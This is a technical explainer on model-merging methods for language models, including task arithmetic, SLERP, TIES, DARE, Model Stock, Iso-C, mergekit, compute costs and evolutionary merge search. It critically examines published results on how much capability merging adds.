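To remove a behaviour with a task vector, someone first fine-tunes a model to show more of it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on toxic comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. A task vector contains everything that the fine-tuning changed, including the style and subject matter of the comments, so subtracting it can affect more than the targeted behaviour.

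The scale also matters when subtracting a task vector. With image models, Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 scales from 0 to 1 and took the highest one that preserved 95% of ImageNet accuracy, which makes the procedure grade (b). As the scale rose, accuracy on the target task at first fell faster than accuracy on ImageNet. With a random vector of the same size, the two fell at closer to the same rate, so the task vector's direction matters as well as its length. The discussion of direct weight edits covers how well subtraction works on language models.

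Subtraction can also undo a merge made with task arithmetic. Subtracting B from the merged weights (1.1, −0.7, 0.7, 1.3) gives parent A exactly. This doesn't work for methods that discard changes.

### SLERP

Averaging two lists of numbers usually produces a shorter one, in the geometric sense of length. Two lists of equal length at right angles have an average only 71% as long. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, avoids this by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. Ken Shoemake published it in 1985 for animating rotations in computer graphics. For two models θ_A and θ_B with an angle Ω between them, and t running from 0 to 1, it is

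θ = [sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω]·θ_A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·θ_B

The parents in the example are 27 degrees apart, so at the halfway point SLERP gives each a coefficient of 0.514 instead of 0.5, and the result is within 3% of the plain average. Fine-tuning changes each weight very little, so real models from one base are much closer together, and SLERP on their weights gives almost the same model as averaging.

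SLERP differs more from linear averaging when it works on the task vectors, as one of mergekit's variants allows. If the vectors are at right angles, each gets a coefficient of 0.71 at the halfway point, which is task arithmetic at scale 0.71. Standard SLERP merges only two models, but another mergekit variant accepts more. Arcee AI lists SLERP for moving smoothly from one model to another, a more modest aim than combining skills. The theory of merging doesn't require a good model's weight vector to be the same length as its parents'.

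### TIES

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) to fix two problems. One is dilution, where a change that matters to one model shrinks because the others barely moved that weight. The other is changes with opposite signs cancelling. For each position, the method does the following:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
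2. Elect a sign. Add up the trimmed changes at that position and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge. Average the non-zero changes that have the elected sign, and ignore the others.

The merged model is θ₀ + λτ_m, where τ_m is the list of these averages. When no data is available for tuning, Yadav and colleagues suggest keeping 20% of the entries and setting λ = 1.

Keeping the top half in the example leaves A = (0.4, 0, 0, 0.3) and B = (−0.3, 0, 0.5, 0). The changes to the first weight sum to +0.1, so the merged model keeps A's positive change in full and drops B's negative one, whereas under task arithmetic the two nearly cancelled. The merged weights are (1.4, −0.5, 0.7, 1.1). The second weight returns to its base value because the changes to it were small enough to be trimmed, even though both parents had lowered it. After trimming, no weight has two changes of the same sign left to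 average. Without trimming, the fourth weight would get the average of 0.3 and 0.2 and end up at 1.05.

A small margin can decide the vote. If fine-tuning had raised A's first weight by 0.29 instead of 0.4, the total would be −0.01, and the merged weight would drop from 1.4 to 0.7. With task arithmetic, it would drop only from 1.1 to 0.99.

Experiments by Yadav and colleagues support trimming. Models for eleven tasks performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their weight changes as with all of them. Reversing the signs of these large changes ruined performance, while reversing the other 80% made little difference. The evidence for the vote is weaker. Yadav and colleagues found about as many sign conflicts among ten models fine-tuned on the same task as among models for different tasks, and they suspect different sets of weights can do the same job. A sign conflict therefore doesn't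 necessarily mean that two skills conflict.

The vote also gives the wrong sign fairly often. With eleven merged adapters, TIES scored 66.4%, but it scored 72.0% when the signs came from a model trained on all eleven tasks together. That model scored 73.1%. In a test that left out one step at a time, the adapters' score fell by 0.1 points without trimming, 1.1 without the vote, and 5.2 with the scale fixed at 1. For T5-base, each omission lowered the score by 1.4 to 2.5 points, and the scale again mattered most.

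Published versions of TIES also differ. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give a formula that divides by the number of all parents, not just those that agree, which would halve every change in the example. *SimMerge* (2026), a paper on choosing merge methods automatically, applies a TIES-style rule directly to two models' weights, without subtracting a base. If the signs differ, it keeps the weight with the larger absolute value. It sets weights below a threshold to zero, whereas TIES returns trimmed weights to their base values. In the example, the *SimMerge* version would find no conflicts, because each weight has the same sign in both parents, and with a low threshold it would give a weighted average.

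### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale) also starts from the idea that most of the changes made by fine-tuning are redundant, but it deletes them at random. Each change δ in a task vector becomes

δ̂ = 0 with probability p

δ̂ = δ/(1 − p) otherwise

With p = 0.9, about nine in ten changes disappear and the rest become ten times larger. Yu and colleagues explain the rescaling by the way a layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Each change survives with probability 1 − p and is then multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so its expected contribution to the sum stays the same. Without rescaling, the models got noticeably worse once 30% or 40% of the changes were gone.

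DARE prepares task vectors, and another method combines them. Suppose p is 0.5, and a random draw keeps A's changes to weights 1 and 3 and B's changes to weights 3 and 4. Doubling the kept changes turns A into (0.8, 0, 0, 0) and B into (0, 0, 1.0, 0.4), and task arithmetic then gives (1.8, −0.5, 1.2, 1.2). A draw that keeps exactly the changes the first one dropped gives (0.4, −0.9, 0.2, 1.4). The two results are very different, but their average is (1.1, −0.7, 0.7, 1.3), which is what task arithmetic gives without DARE.

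The argument about expected sums covers only the average. In a model with four weights, the sum from a single draw can be far from that average, while in a large model each sum adds thousands of products and the errors tend to cancel. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a higher p, and that a model with 70 billion weights could lose 99% of its changes with little effect. The deletion has to be applied to the changes. When they deleted only 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves, performance fell almost to zero.

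Yu and colleagues expected the deletions to reduce interference, because two parents rarely keep a change at the same position. With p = 0.9, this happens at about one position in a hundred. But the surviving changes are ten times larger, and the expected result is still the plain sum, so DARE doesn't resolve conflicts the way TIES does. Whether it helps in a merge depends on the models, and mergekit lets users combine it with either plain addition or TIES. The same DARE recipe will produce different models unless the random seed is the same.

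DARE fails when the weight changes are large, as in continued pre-training, where a model goes on learning from large amounts of text. This soon produces changes of around 0.03, about fifteen times the usual size after fine-tuning.

### Model Stock

Dong-Hwan Jang and colleagues introduced Model Stock in 2024 for several fine-tuned versions of a model that have learned similar things. Such versions scatter around an unknown centre, and the average of very many of them would come close to it. With only a few, the average still contains much of their random variation. Model Stock pulls the average back towards the base to compensate. In the notation of Hitit and colleagues, for N parents,

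θ = t·θ_avg + (1 − t)·θ₀

t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ)

where φ is the average angle between the parents' task vectors, which the method measures separately for each layer. It needs no test data.

The formula for t follows from a simple picture. Suppose that every task vector is the same shared step d plus a random deviation of length s, with all the deviations at right angles to d and to one another. Averaging N vectors leaves d intact and cuts the squared length of the deviation to s²/N. The point on the line from the base to the average that lies closest to the centre is then at

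t = |d|² / (|d|² + s²/N)

and since cos φ = |d|²/(|d|² + s²) in this picture, the two formulas for t are the same. Two parents at 60 degrees give t = 0.67, and ten give 0.91, because a larger group has a more reliable average.

The picture doesn't fit parents with unrelated skills. Two task vectors at 87 degrees give t of about 0.1, so after averaging, the merged model keeps only a twentieth of each parent's change. The picture also doesn't allow for the 99-degree angle between A and B in the example, where the formula gives t = −0.37 and moves the model away from both parents. If fine-tuning had raised B's first weight by 0.3 instead of lowering it, the angle would be 53 degrees, t would be 0.75, and the merged weights would be (1.26, −0.57, 0.39, 0.99).

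Hitit and colleagues acknowledge that Model Stock was not designed for parents trained on different data, and include it in their comparison partly as a stress test. Model Stock stayed very close to the base model.

### Subspace methods

Subspace methods treat each table of weight changes as a whole. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is one column multiplied by one row, and has a strength called its singular value. When people add many task vectors, a few strong patterns tend to dominate the total, and the patterns that other tasks depend on become relatively weak.

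Iso-C, which Daniel Marczak and colleagues introduced in 2025, evens out the strengths. Following the description by Hitit and colleagues, it takes the sum of the task vectors for one table, T, and calculates

T = U S Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths σ₁, …, σᵣ

σ̄ = (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)/r

θ = θ₀ + λσ̄UVᵀ

The columns of U and V hold the patterns. Iso-C keeps them all and gives every one the average strength.

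In the example, Iso-C arranges the summed changes as a table with the rows (0.1, −0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). The table's two patterns have strengths of 0.71 and 0.21, which average 0.46. Rebuilding the table with both strengths set to that average gives the rows (0.3, −0.35) and (0.35, 0.3), so the merged weights are (1.3, −0.85, 0.55, 1.1). The second weight falls to −0.85, although it was −0.6 in both parents. This can't happen in TIES at scale 1, which never moves a weight further than the parent that changed it most. Iso-C relies on the weaker patterns holding useful skills, and if they are mostly noise, it amplifies the noise.

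Hitit and colleagues compared merging methods on language models and found that Iso-C did worse as the number of parents grew. They attribute this to merged models moving too far from the base. They measured distances of 100 to more than 300 for Iso-C and another subspace method, and generally under 50 for task arithmetic. But evening out the strengths can't make the total change longer, and in the example it shortens it from 0.74 to 0.65. By the printed formulas, then, Iso-C should end up no further from the base than task arithmetic when both use scale 1. Most likely, their task arithmetic averaged the vectors, as their discussion suggests, while Iso-C used the sum. If so, part of Iso-C's poor result may come from its scale.

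TSV-Merge, the other subspace method in that measurement, keeps only each parent's strongest patterns and adjusts them so that patterns from different parents are at right angles to each other. Subspace Boosting is gentler than Iso-C because it only raises the weak patterns to a minimum strength.

Subspaces can also save storage. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces a large collection of task vectors with a smaller set of mixtures, which the usual methods can then merge. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique, works badly for this because its directions have arbitrary signs, so adding one may subtract a skill. The method therefore allows only mixtures with positive shares that sum to 1. With a quarter as many vectors, it kept up to 97% of the full collection's performance. To subtract a single task later, the user rebuilds its vector approximately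 from the mixtures, and any errors carry over into the edited model.

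## What does a merge cost in hardware, time and skill?

Making one merge takes very little computation. A laptop without a graphics card can merge two small models in minutes once the files are on its disk. Finding a merge worth keeping takes much more, because someone has to run each candidate on test questions, and testing one candidate can take tens of thousands of times as much arithmetic as making it.

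### Mergekit

The usual tool for merging language models is mergekit. Charles Goddard built it as a platform for experiments "that anyone can use, even with low-end hardware", as he put it when he joined Arcee AI in January 2024 (McQuade and Goddard (2024), in *Arcee AI and mergekit unite*, announced the move). The user writes the merge recipe in a short text file and runs one command that names the file and an output folder. A TIES merge of two fine-tuned models needs only this:

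```
merge_method: ties
base_model: mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1
models:
  - model: example/medical-fine-tune
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
  - model: example/coding-fine-tune
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
parameters:
  density: 0.2
dtype: float16
```

The density is the share of weight changes that TIES keeps, and the last line specifies two bytes per weight. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) chose this format in *Arcee's MergeKit* so that people without coding experience could write recipes, share them and change each other's. Arcee AI has also offered a web app that takes such a file and a Hugging Face access token, performs the merge and uploads the result to the user's account.

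Mergekit runs on small machines because it breaks a merge into operations on single tables, loads only the tables that the next operation needs, and orders the operations to minimize memory use. The largest table in Mistral-7B holds its token embeddings, 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, which take up about 260 MB. Loading that table from a base model and two parents takes less than 0.8 GB. Arcee AI says an ordinary processor is sufficient and 8 GB of graphics memory is enough to speed up the work.

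The current version offers averaging, several kinds of SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and Model Stock. It also has DELLA, a variant of DARE that is more likely to drop small changes than large ones, and a "passthrough" method that copies layers unchanged. None of these methods needs example data. The list does not include Fisher merging or RegMean, which do need it.

Mergekit's licence has changed twice. McQuade and Goddard promised in 2024 that all of mergekit would stay open source. Arcee AI then announced in *Meet MergeKit v0.1* that it was moving to the Business Source License, which lets people read the code but restricts some commercial uses. Some users objected and started *mergekitty*, a copy of the last version under the old licence. On 31 October 2025 Arcee AI returned mergekit to an ordinary open-source licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License. Atkins (2025) explained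 in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots* that the company had wanted to stop large competitors from selling the tool as a service, but that any custom licence creates grey areas. The changes had little effect on who could merge models, since anyone could keep using the older version.

### The arithmetic of one merge

Task arithmetic with two parents takes seven operations per weight: two subtractions to get the task vectors, three multiplications for the coefficients and the overall scale, and two additions. A model with 7 billion weights needs 49 billion operations, which a laptop processor finishes in seconds. Moving the model files takes longer. The table assumes two bytes per weight, a disk that moves 2 GB per second, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

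| | 7 billion weights | 397 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 14 GB | 794 GB |
| Data read (base and two parents) | 42 GB | 2,382 GB |
| Data written | 14 GB | 794 GB |
| Operations | 49 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Time to read and write | 28 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Time to download the three models | 56 minutes | 53 hours |

For a model with 397 billion weights, slightly fewer than the largest Llama 3, the arithmetic of a merge takes only a minute or two, but the merge needs about 3.2 terabytes of disk space and two days of downloading. For mixture-of-experts models, the merge has to process every expert, including the ones that a given token would skip.

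Some methods need more arithmetic. TIES ranks the changes by size, and subspace methods such as Iso-C need a singular value decomposition of every table, which can take tens of thousands of operations per weight. That still takes less computation than testing the result once on a thousand questions.

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. By this measure, the merge needs roughly as much arithmetic as training on one token or writing four tokens of an answer. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MERGE³* that testing 1,000 merged models on about 1,000 maths questions each takes 4×10¹⁸ operations, or 4×10¹⁵ per model. The next table compares these figures with rough estimates for training. The fine-tune in the table makes three passes over 1,069 worked questions of 300 tokens each.

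| Operation on a 7-billion-weight model | Arithmetic operations | Multiple of one merge |
|---|---|---|
| One merge by task arithmetic | 5×10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Testing one merge on 1,000 questions | 4×10¹⁵ | 80 thousand |
| Small fine-tune | 4×10¹⁶ | 800 thousand |
| Testing 1,000 merges | 4×10¹⁸ | 80 million |
| Continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens | 4×10²¹ | 80 billion |
| Pre-training on one trillion tokens | 4×10²² | 800 billion |

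Goddard and colleagues put the cost of training Mistral-7B at 2 to 3 million US dollars. The table doesn't include this in the cost of the merge.

### What still takes money or skill

Someone has to choose the parents, the method and the coefficients. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI report in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) that many people consider this "a form of black art or alchemy". Poor choices can produce a merge that scores far below its best parent. For their baselines, they merged three models with mergekit, using settings from a popular online guide because mergekit had no defaults. On a Japanese maths test where the best parent scored 30.0%, the TIES merge scored 4.4% and a stack of layers from two models scored 0.0%.

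Chat formats are a more tedious problem. Chat models learn to expect particular markers at the start and end of each turn, and these vary between fine-tuners. If the merged model no longer handles the markers in its prompts reliably, it may answer badly or fail to stop. Mergekit can copy a marker's embedding from one chosen parent to all the others before merging. It can also automatically choose the most common chat format among the parents, but this doesn't help when there are two parents with different formats. Akiba and colleagues' parent models also laid out answers differently, so in testing the team took the last number in each output as the answer.

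Running a merged model takes more hardware than making it. A 14 GB model fits on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The model with 397 billion weights would need at least 34 such cards, and even compressed to half a byte per weight it would need about 200 GB. Someone with a laptop and a large disk can therefore make a merged model that is too large for them to test.

### Evolutionary search

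Akiba and colleagues replaced manual guesswork with an automatic search to build a model that could do maths in Japanese. They started from three models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B: Shisa Gamma, a general Japanese model, and two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel. They searched over both the coefficients for mixing weights and the order of layers.

In the weight search, every candidate was a TIES merge with DARE. Each of the three parents had two settings, how much of its task vector to keep and its coefficient, so the search covered only six numbers. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too little data.

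The algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of recipes at random from a region around a starting guess. After each batch, it moves and reshapes that region towards the recipes that scored best. Akiba and colleagues' formula for batch size gives nine recipes per batch for a search over six numbers. They ran 1,000 trials and kept the recipe with the highest score.

The merged model in each trial answered 1,069 questions from the GSM8K maths test, translated into Japanese, which made more than a million answers across all trials. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues couldn't use GSM8K's training questions because the maths parent models had already been trained on them. The scores below, in per cent, come from another 250 questions that they kept for the final test and didn't use to choose the winner.

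| Model | Japanese maths | General Japanese (average of nine tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, no search | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| TIES with DARE, no search | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent on the maths test | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Weight search | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Layer search | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Weight search, then layer search | 55.2 | 66.2 |

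The weight search raised the maths score 22 points above the best parent's and nearly 17 above that of the same method without the search. Much of the gain probably came from getting the maths models to answer in Japanese. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English, so its 18.4% when required to answer in Japanese is due more to the language than to weak maths. The merged model still scored well below WizardMath's English result.

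The winning coefficients were similar for all three parents and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of diluting them as an average would. It also kept much more of Shisa Gamma's task vector than of the other two. This fits the earlier finding that DARE fails on models after continued pre-training. The Japanese base model behind Shisa Gamma had trained on a further 100 billion tokens. Akiba and colleagues suggest this took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

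Akiba and colleagues compared their search with fine-tuning each parent on the same 1,069 questions, using three learning rates and both full training and adapters. The comparison is fair in data but not in computation, because by the estimates above the search used about a hundred times as much arithmetic as one such fine-tune. They also didn't fine-tune the merged model, which would have been a stronger competitor. Their result shows that searching with a thousand questions can produce a better model than training on them, but it takes much more computing time.

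The layer search changed the path through the layers without changing the weights. Two models of 32 layers each, with the combined sequence repeated three times, gave 192 slots, and the search decided which to include. It also set a scaling number for each jump between layers, because a layer tends to work poorly when its input comes from a layer it didn't follow in training. Removing these numbers from the finished model lowered its score by more than 20 points. The search ran 100 rounds of 128 candidates on 200 questions each, or 2.56 million answers, more than twice as many as the weight search. Starting from the weight-searched model, it added 3.2 points on the maths test and increased the model's size from 7 to 10 billion weights. That gain is eight questions out of 250, which is within chance variation.

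The search can partly make up for a poor choice of parent models. When Akiba and colleagues added models unrelated to Japanese or maths, such as German and biomedical ones, the maths score fell from 50.0% with none added to 48.4% with four and 40.8% with eight. The search still needs some suitable parents, and for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights they found only two. The weight search reached 31.2% from those parents, which scored 13.2% and 8.0%. A merge of Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, also beat LLaVA on two Japanese image tests.

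Searching for a good merge uses compute mostly for evaluation instead of training. Building all 1,000 merges by simple task arithmetic would take about 5×10¹³ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the number needed to generate the models' answers. The search needs no gradients, so a card that can run the model can also run the search, but it has to run the model for a long time. If an AI agent proposes the edits, running the agent takes additional compute. Mencattini and colleagues found that a single NVIDIA 4090, a high-end consumer card, could test eight merges on 1,000 questions in twelve hours. At that rate, testing 1,000 merges would take 62 days.

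### Cheaper search

Mencattini and colleagues cut this to less than a day by testing fewer recipes on far fewer questions. Their search tested 175 recipes, in seven rounds of 25, each on a random sample of 20 to 100 questions. A score on 20 questions is very noisy because one question moves it by five percentage points, so they added a statistical correction from the theory behind school and university admission tests.

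Item response theory describes each question by its difficulty β and the abilities α that it calls for, and each model by its own abilities γ. The chance that the model answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β − α·γ))

Mencattini and colleagues took the values for the questions from public leaderboard results, and estimated each parent's abilities by having it answer the full set once. They then assumed that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents':

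γ_merged = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂

Only the two λ values remain unknown, and a few answers are enough to estimate them. In the simpler of their two versions, the estimated score for a merge tested on n of N questions is

score = (n/N) × (share correct of the n) + (1 − n/N) × (average P on the rest)

With 20 questions out of 1,000, the formula gives the real answers 2% of the weight and the predictions 98%. On six published merges and five benchmarks, its estimates had smaller errors than the plain score on the sample. Its weak point is the assumption that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, which works badly when interference leaves the merged model worse than either parent. Mencattini and colleagues reply that they care only about merges that improve on their parents, but a search also has to recognise bad candidates to discard them.

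They compared the resulting models with Sakana AI's published one on Japanese maths questions. Times are for one 4090 card.

| Search | Candidates | Questions per candidate | Time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days (estimate) | 49 |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 100 | 21 hours | 42 |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 50 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38 |
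| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 30 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38 |
| Mencattini and colleagues | 175 | 20 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34 |

Mencattini and colleagues did reduce the arithmetic, fifty-fold by their account, but the table shows a loss of 7 points with 100 questions and 15 points with 20, despite their claim of "preserving performance". The fifty-fold figure appears to be for the 100-question run, which needed 17,500 answers from the candidates and a few thousand from the parents, about a fiftieth of the million answers in the original search.

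Small searches for merge settings worked well across languages. On translated maths questions, searched merges of a maths model and a model fine-tuned for the target language scored 10 to 20 points higher than either parent, while standard merges with unsearched settings often scored lower than the parents. A search with 20 questions per language also produced one model for Italian, English, German and Dutch that beat each single-language model on a science test, by 4 points in English and 19 in Dutch. To check that the search wasn't just adapting the model to the question format, Mencattini and colleagues merged the Italian model with itself, and its score fell. This is a weak check, because a self-merge can only rescale or thin out one task vector and has no second parent whose answer format it could pick up.

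Using even fewer questions would save little time. Going from 30 questions to 20 raised the rate only from 16.7 to 17.1 candidates an hour, so each candidate still took about three and a half minutes. Most of that time is presumably spent building the merge and loading it onto the card.

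## How much capability does merging add?

A merge can succeed by keeping its parents' skills, so that one model does the work of several, by scoring higher than the base model and every parent, or by doing something that none of its parents could. In experiments, skills usually survive a merge with some loss, and a merge of a mixed set of public models scores about one percentage point higher than their base model. New abilities are rare and narrow.

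### Keeping the parents' skills

Ilharco and colleagues provided early evidence in 2022 by merging eight fine-tuned versions of CLIP. They divided each merged model's accuracy on a task by the accuracy of the version fine-tuned for that task alone, so 100% means the merge lost nothing. Merges of two task vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight reached 91.2%. They chose the scale on held-out data, so these are grade (b) results. The 91.2% is also a best case, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues later got only 76.5% when they added eight vectors to the smallest CLIP model.

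Adding outside task vectors to a text model helped much less. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5-base on four text classification tasks and found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face. They tried adding each one's task vector to their own models and kept the one that did best on held-out data. Average accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.6%, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on the four tasks.

In 2023 Yu and colleagues used DARE to combine language models fine-tuned for instruction following, maths and code. Their paper's title describes this as absorbing abilities "as a free lunch". But *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) points out that research of this period rarely merged more than two or three language models, or used models with more than 13 billion weights, and mostly tested the merged models on tasks their parents had trained on.

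A larger test used PaLM-2, a family of Google models whose weights are not public. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights on each of eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering multiple-choice questions, starting once from the plain pre-trained models and once from versions that had already learned to follow instructions. This gave them 64 specialists, from which they built 384 merges of two to eight parents using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES.

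Merges kept much more of the specialists' performance when the specialists were made from an instruction-tuned model instead of a plain one. At 8 billion weights, merging two specialists made from the plain model kept 66% of their performance, and merging eight kept 39%. With specialists made from the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 91% and 86%. Larger models also did better, and merges of instruction-tuned models with 64 billion weights came close to the specialists.

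These percentages overstate how much merging adds to strong base models. An instruction-tuned model can already do part of each task before specialist training, so a merge that added nothing would still score well above zero. Yadav and colleagues conclude that, even at scale, merged models often do worse than the specialists on the specialists' own tasks.

Hitit and colleagues tried a simpler mixture, combining medical and maths specialists. For Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, they merged three public medical versions with each other, did the same with three public maths versions, and then merged all six. With 8 billion weights, the six-parent merge did about as well on medical tests as the all-medical merge, and about as well on maths tests as the all-maths merge. The smaller model showed the same pattern with task arithmetic and TIES, but some subspace methods lost more. So mixing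 the two fields did little harm beyond that of merging within one field. The comparison doesn't measure how much each merge lost against the best single specialist.

Some of the loss comes from the limits of merging itself. Yang and colleagues found that no choice of merging coefficients reaches the best weights. They also trained the unmerged base model on a held-out set a tenth the size of the original training data. On image tasks, this beat task arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges with their best coefficients. Someone who has a modest amount of example data and can run gradient training may therefore get a better model by training the base model instead of merging, and a better one still by merging first and then training the result.

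### Beating the base model and every parent

Organisations and hobbyists usually have whatever fine-tuned models are available, which overlap or conflict, rather than a tidy set of specialists. Hitit and colleagues reproduced this situation with four base models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. For each, they collected twelve public fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face. Those for Llama 3.2 include a maths model, a model for controlling a smart home, and one that evaluates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*.

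The researchers drew fifteen random groups each of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, and also merged all twelve. They used the same groups for every merging method. They tested each merged model on sixteen benchmarks in subjects such as common sense, science, medicine and logic, and used its average accuracy as its score. The table gives the average change in score from the base model, in percentage points, across all four base models.

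| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 6 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only 12 of the 48 fine-tuned versions beat their own base model on these tests, and the average version scored 1.11 points below its base. Merging them with task arithmetic still produced a small gain. About half of the two-parent merges beat the base model, as did 88% of the four-parent merges and all of those with six or more parents. The gain was largest for Llama 3.1, at 1.62 points with ten parents, and stayed below 0.9 points for the other three base models.

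Perfect success rates for large merges are weaker evidence than they seem because the merged groups overlap. Any two groups of ten drawn from the same twelve models share at least eight, and each base model has only one possible group of all twelve.

Subspace Boosting matched plain task arithmetic with twelve parents but seriously damaged the merged model with two or four. Hitit and colleagues also combined it with TIES, which gave an average gain of 0.36 points with twelve parents. That average may be too high, because the combination's listed scores on the larger Qwen3 model are within 0.01 points of plain task arithmetic's at every merge size, which suggests a copying error. Without that model, the average gain is 0.23 points.

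TIES and Model Stock were safe mainly because they changed the model very little. Hitit and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the scale of TIES rose, so they set it to 0.1 and kept only the largest 10% of weight changes. The usual recommendation is a scale of 1 and the largest 20%. They chose these settings by merging all twelve versions and scoring the results on the same sixteen benchmarks used in the final comparison. Even with that advantage, TIES gained less than a fifth of a point.

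The paper's appendix confirms that task arithmetic in this comparison averaged the task vectors, because a mergekit setting that divides their sum by the number of parents was left on. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so their average was short and the merged model stayed close to the base. With the setting off, accuracy dropped quickly as the scale rose.

With the setting on, accuracy was roughly the same at every scale from 0.1 to 1.9 and fell only at the extreme value of 10. At scale 0.1, a merge of twelve models receives less than a hundredth of each parent's weight changes, which is far too little to carry over much of what a maths or medical model has learned. The gain therefore looks more like a small general improvement that many fine-tuned versions share than a collection of twelve specialities, although accuracy might have varied by a few tenths of a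 point between scales.

Hitit and colleagues also report that, for three of the four base models, task arithmetic beat the best single parent when it merged four or more parents. Their own figures cast doubt on this. The table shows which parent they used as the best and how many of the twelve individual parents scored higher.

| Base model | Base score (%) | "Best" parent (%) | Parents that beat the "best" | Merge of all twelve (%) |
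|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.3 | 50.4 | 2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9 | 59.0 | 2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55.3 | 54.5 | 9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.8 | 58.1 | 8 | 59.5 |

For both Qwen3 models, the supposed best parent isn't the best one. It scores below the base model, while three of the twelve versions of the smaller model and four of the twelve versions of the larger one scored above the base. The merges may still have beaten every parent, but the averages can't establish that. The Llama 3.1 result is more secure, because the merge lost to the listed parent and so would also lose to any better one. The gains over the base models don't depend on this comparison.

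The largest gain that Hitit and colleagues mention is 13.07%, more than ten times the typical gain. It came from applying Iso-C to all twelve versions of Llama 3.2, and it was on one benchmark, PROST, which tests reasoning about physical objects. The same merge lowered the model's average score over the sixteen benchmarks by 2.48 points. If the 13.07 is also in points, the other fifteen scores fell by about 3.5 points on average.

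Hitit and colleagues don't explain the jump. Their results cover more than 2,000 combinations of benchmark, base model, method and merge size, and the largest of so many results is likely to be unusual. It is a poor guide to what merging can achieve, because nobody would choose that merge for general use.

Fan and colleagues' merges of different-sized Qwen models allow a cleaner comparison because each has only two parents, with scores reported for both. Their merge of Qwen2.5-14B into Qwen2.5-32B beat both parents on 11 of the 16 benchmarks and scored below the better parent on the other five. Its average was one point above the larger parent's. Nearly all of that point came from gains on five benchmarks. The largest gain, from 87% to 91% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, amounts to four more correct answers out of a hundred. On the other eleven, the merge and its larger parent were almost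 level.

### More parents and larger models

Adding parent models to a merge helps at first, but each addition then makes less difference. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, 2025) measured this by building 10,866 merges from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each size, they trained nine specialists with identical settings: five in branches of maths, three in sciences and one in programming. They merged groups of one to nine specialists by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and measured the loss on unseen text from all nine fields.

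For a base model with N weights and k parents, the average loss followed

loss = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

As parents are added, the loss approaches a floor, L∞(N). A(N) sets how far above that floor a merge with few parents starts, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, going from one parent to two removes half of A(N), and going from one to nine removes eight-ninths, so the second parent alone brings 56% of the gain available from nine. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that five parents gave about 85% of the gain and six gave 90%.

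The formula comes from simple statistics. Treat the parents as random draws from a population of task vectors with mean μ and spread Σ. Merging k of them with equal shares moves the base model by their average, which has the same mean μ but a spread of only Σ/k. For small moves, the loss near the base weights θ₀ depends on the slope g and the curvature H:

average loss ≈ loss(θ₀) + gᵀμ + ½μᵀHμ + Tr(HΣ)/(2k)

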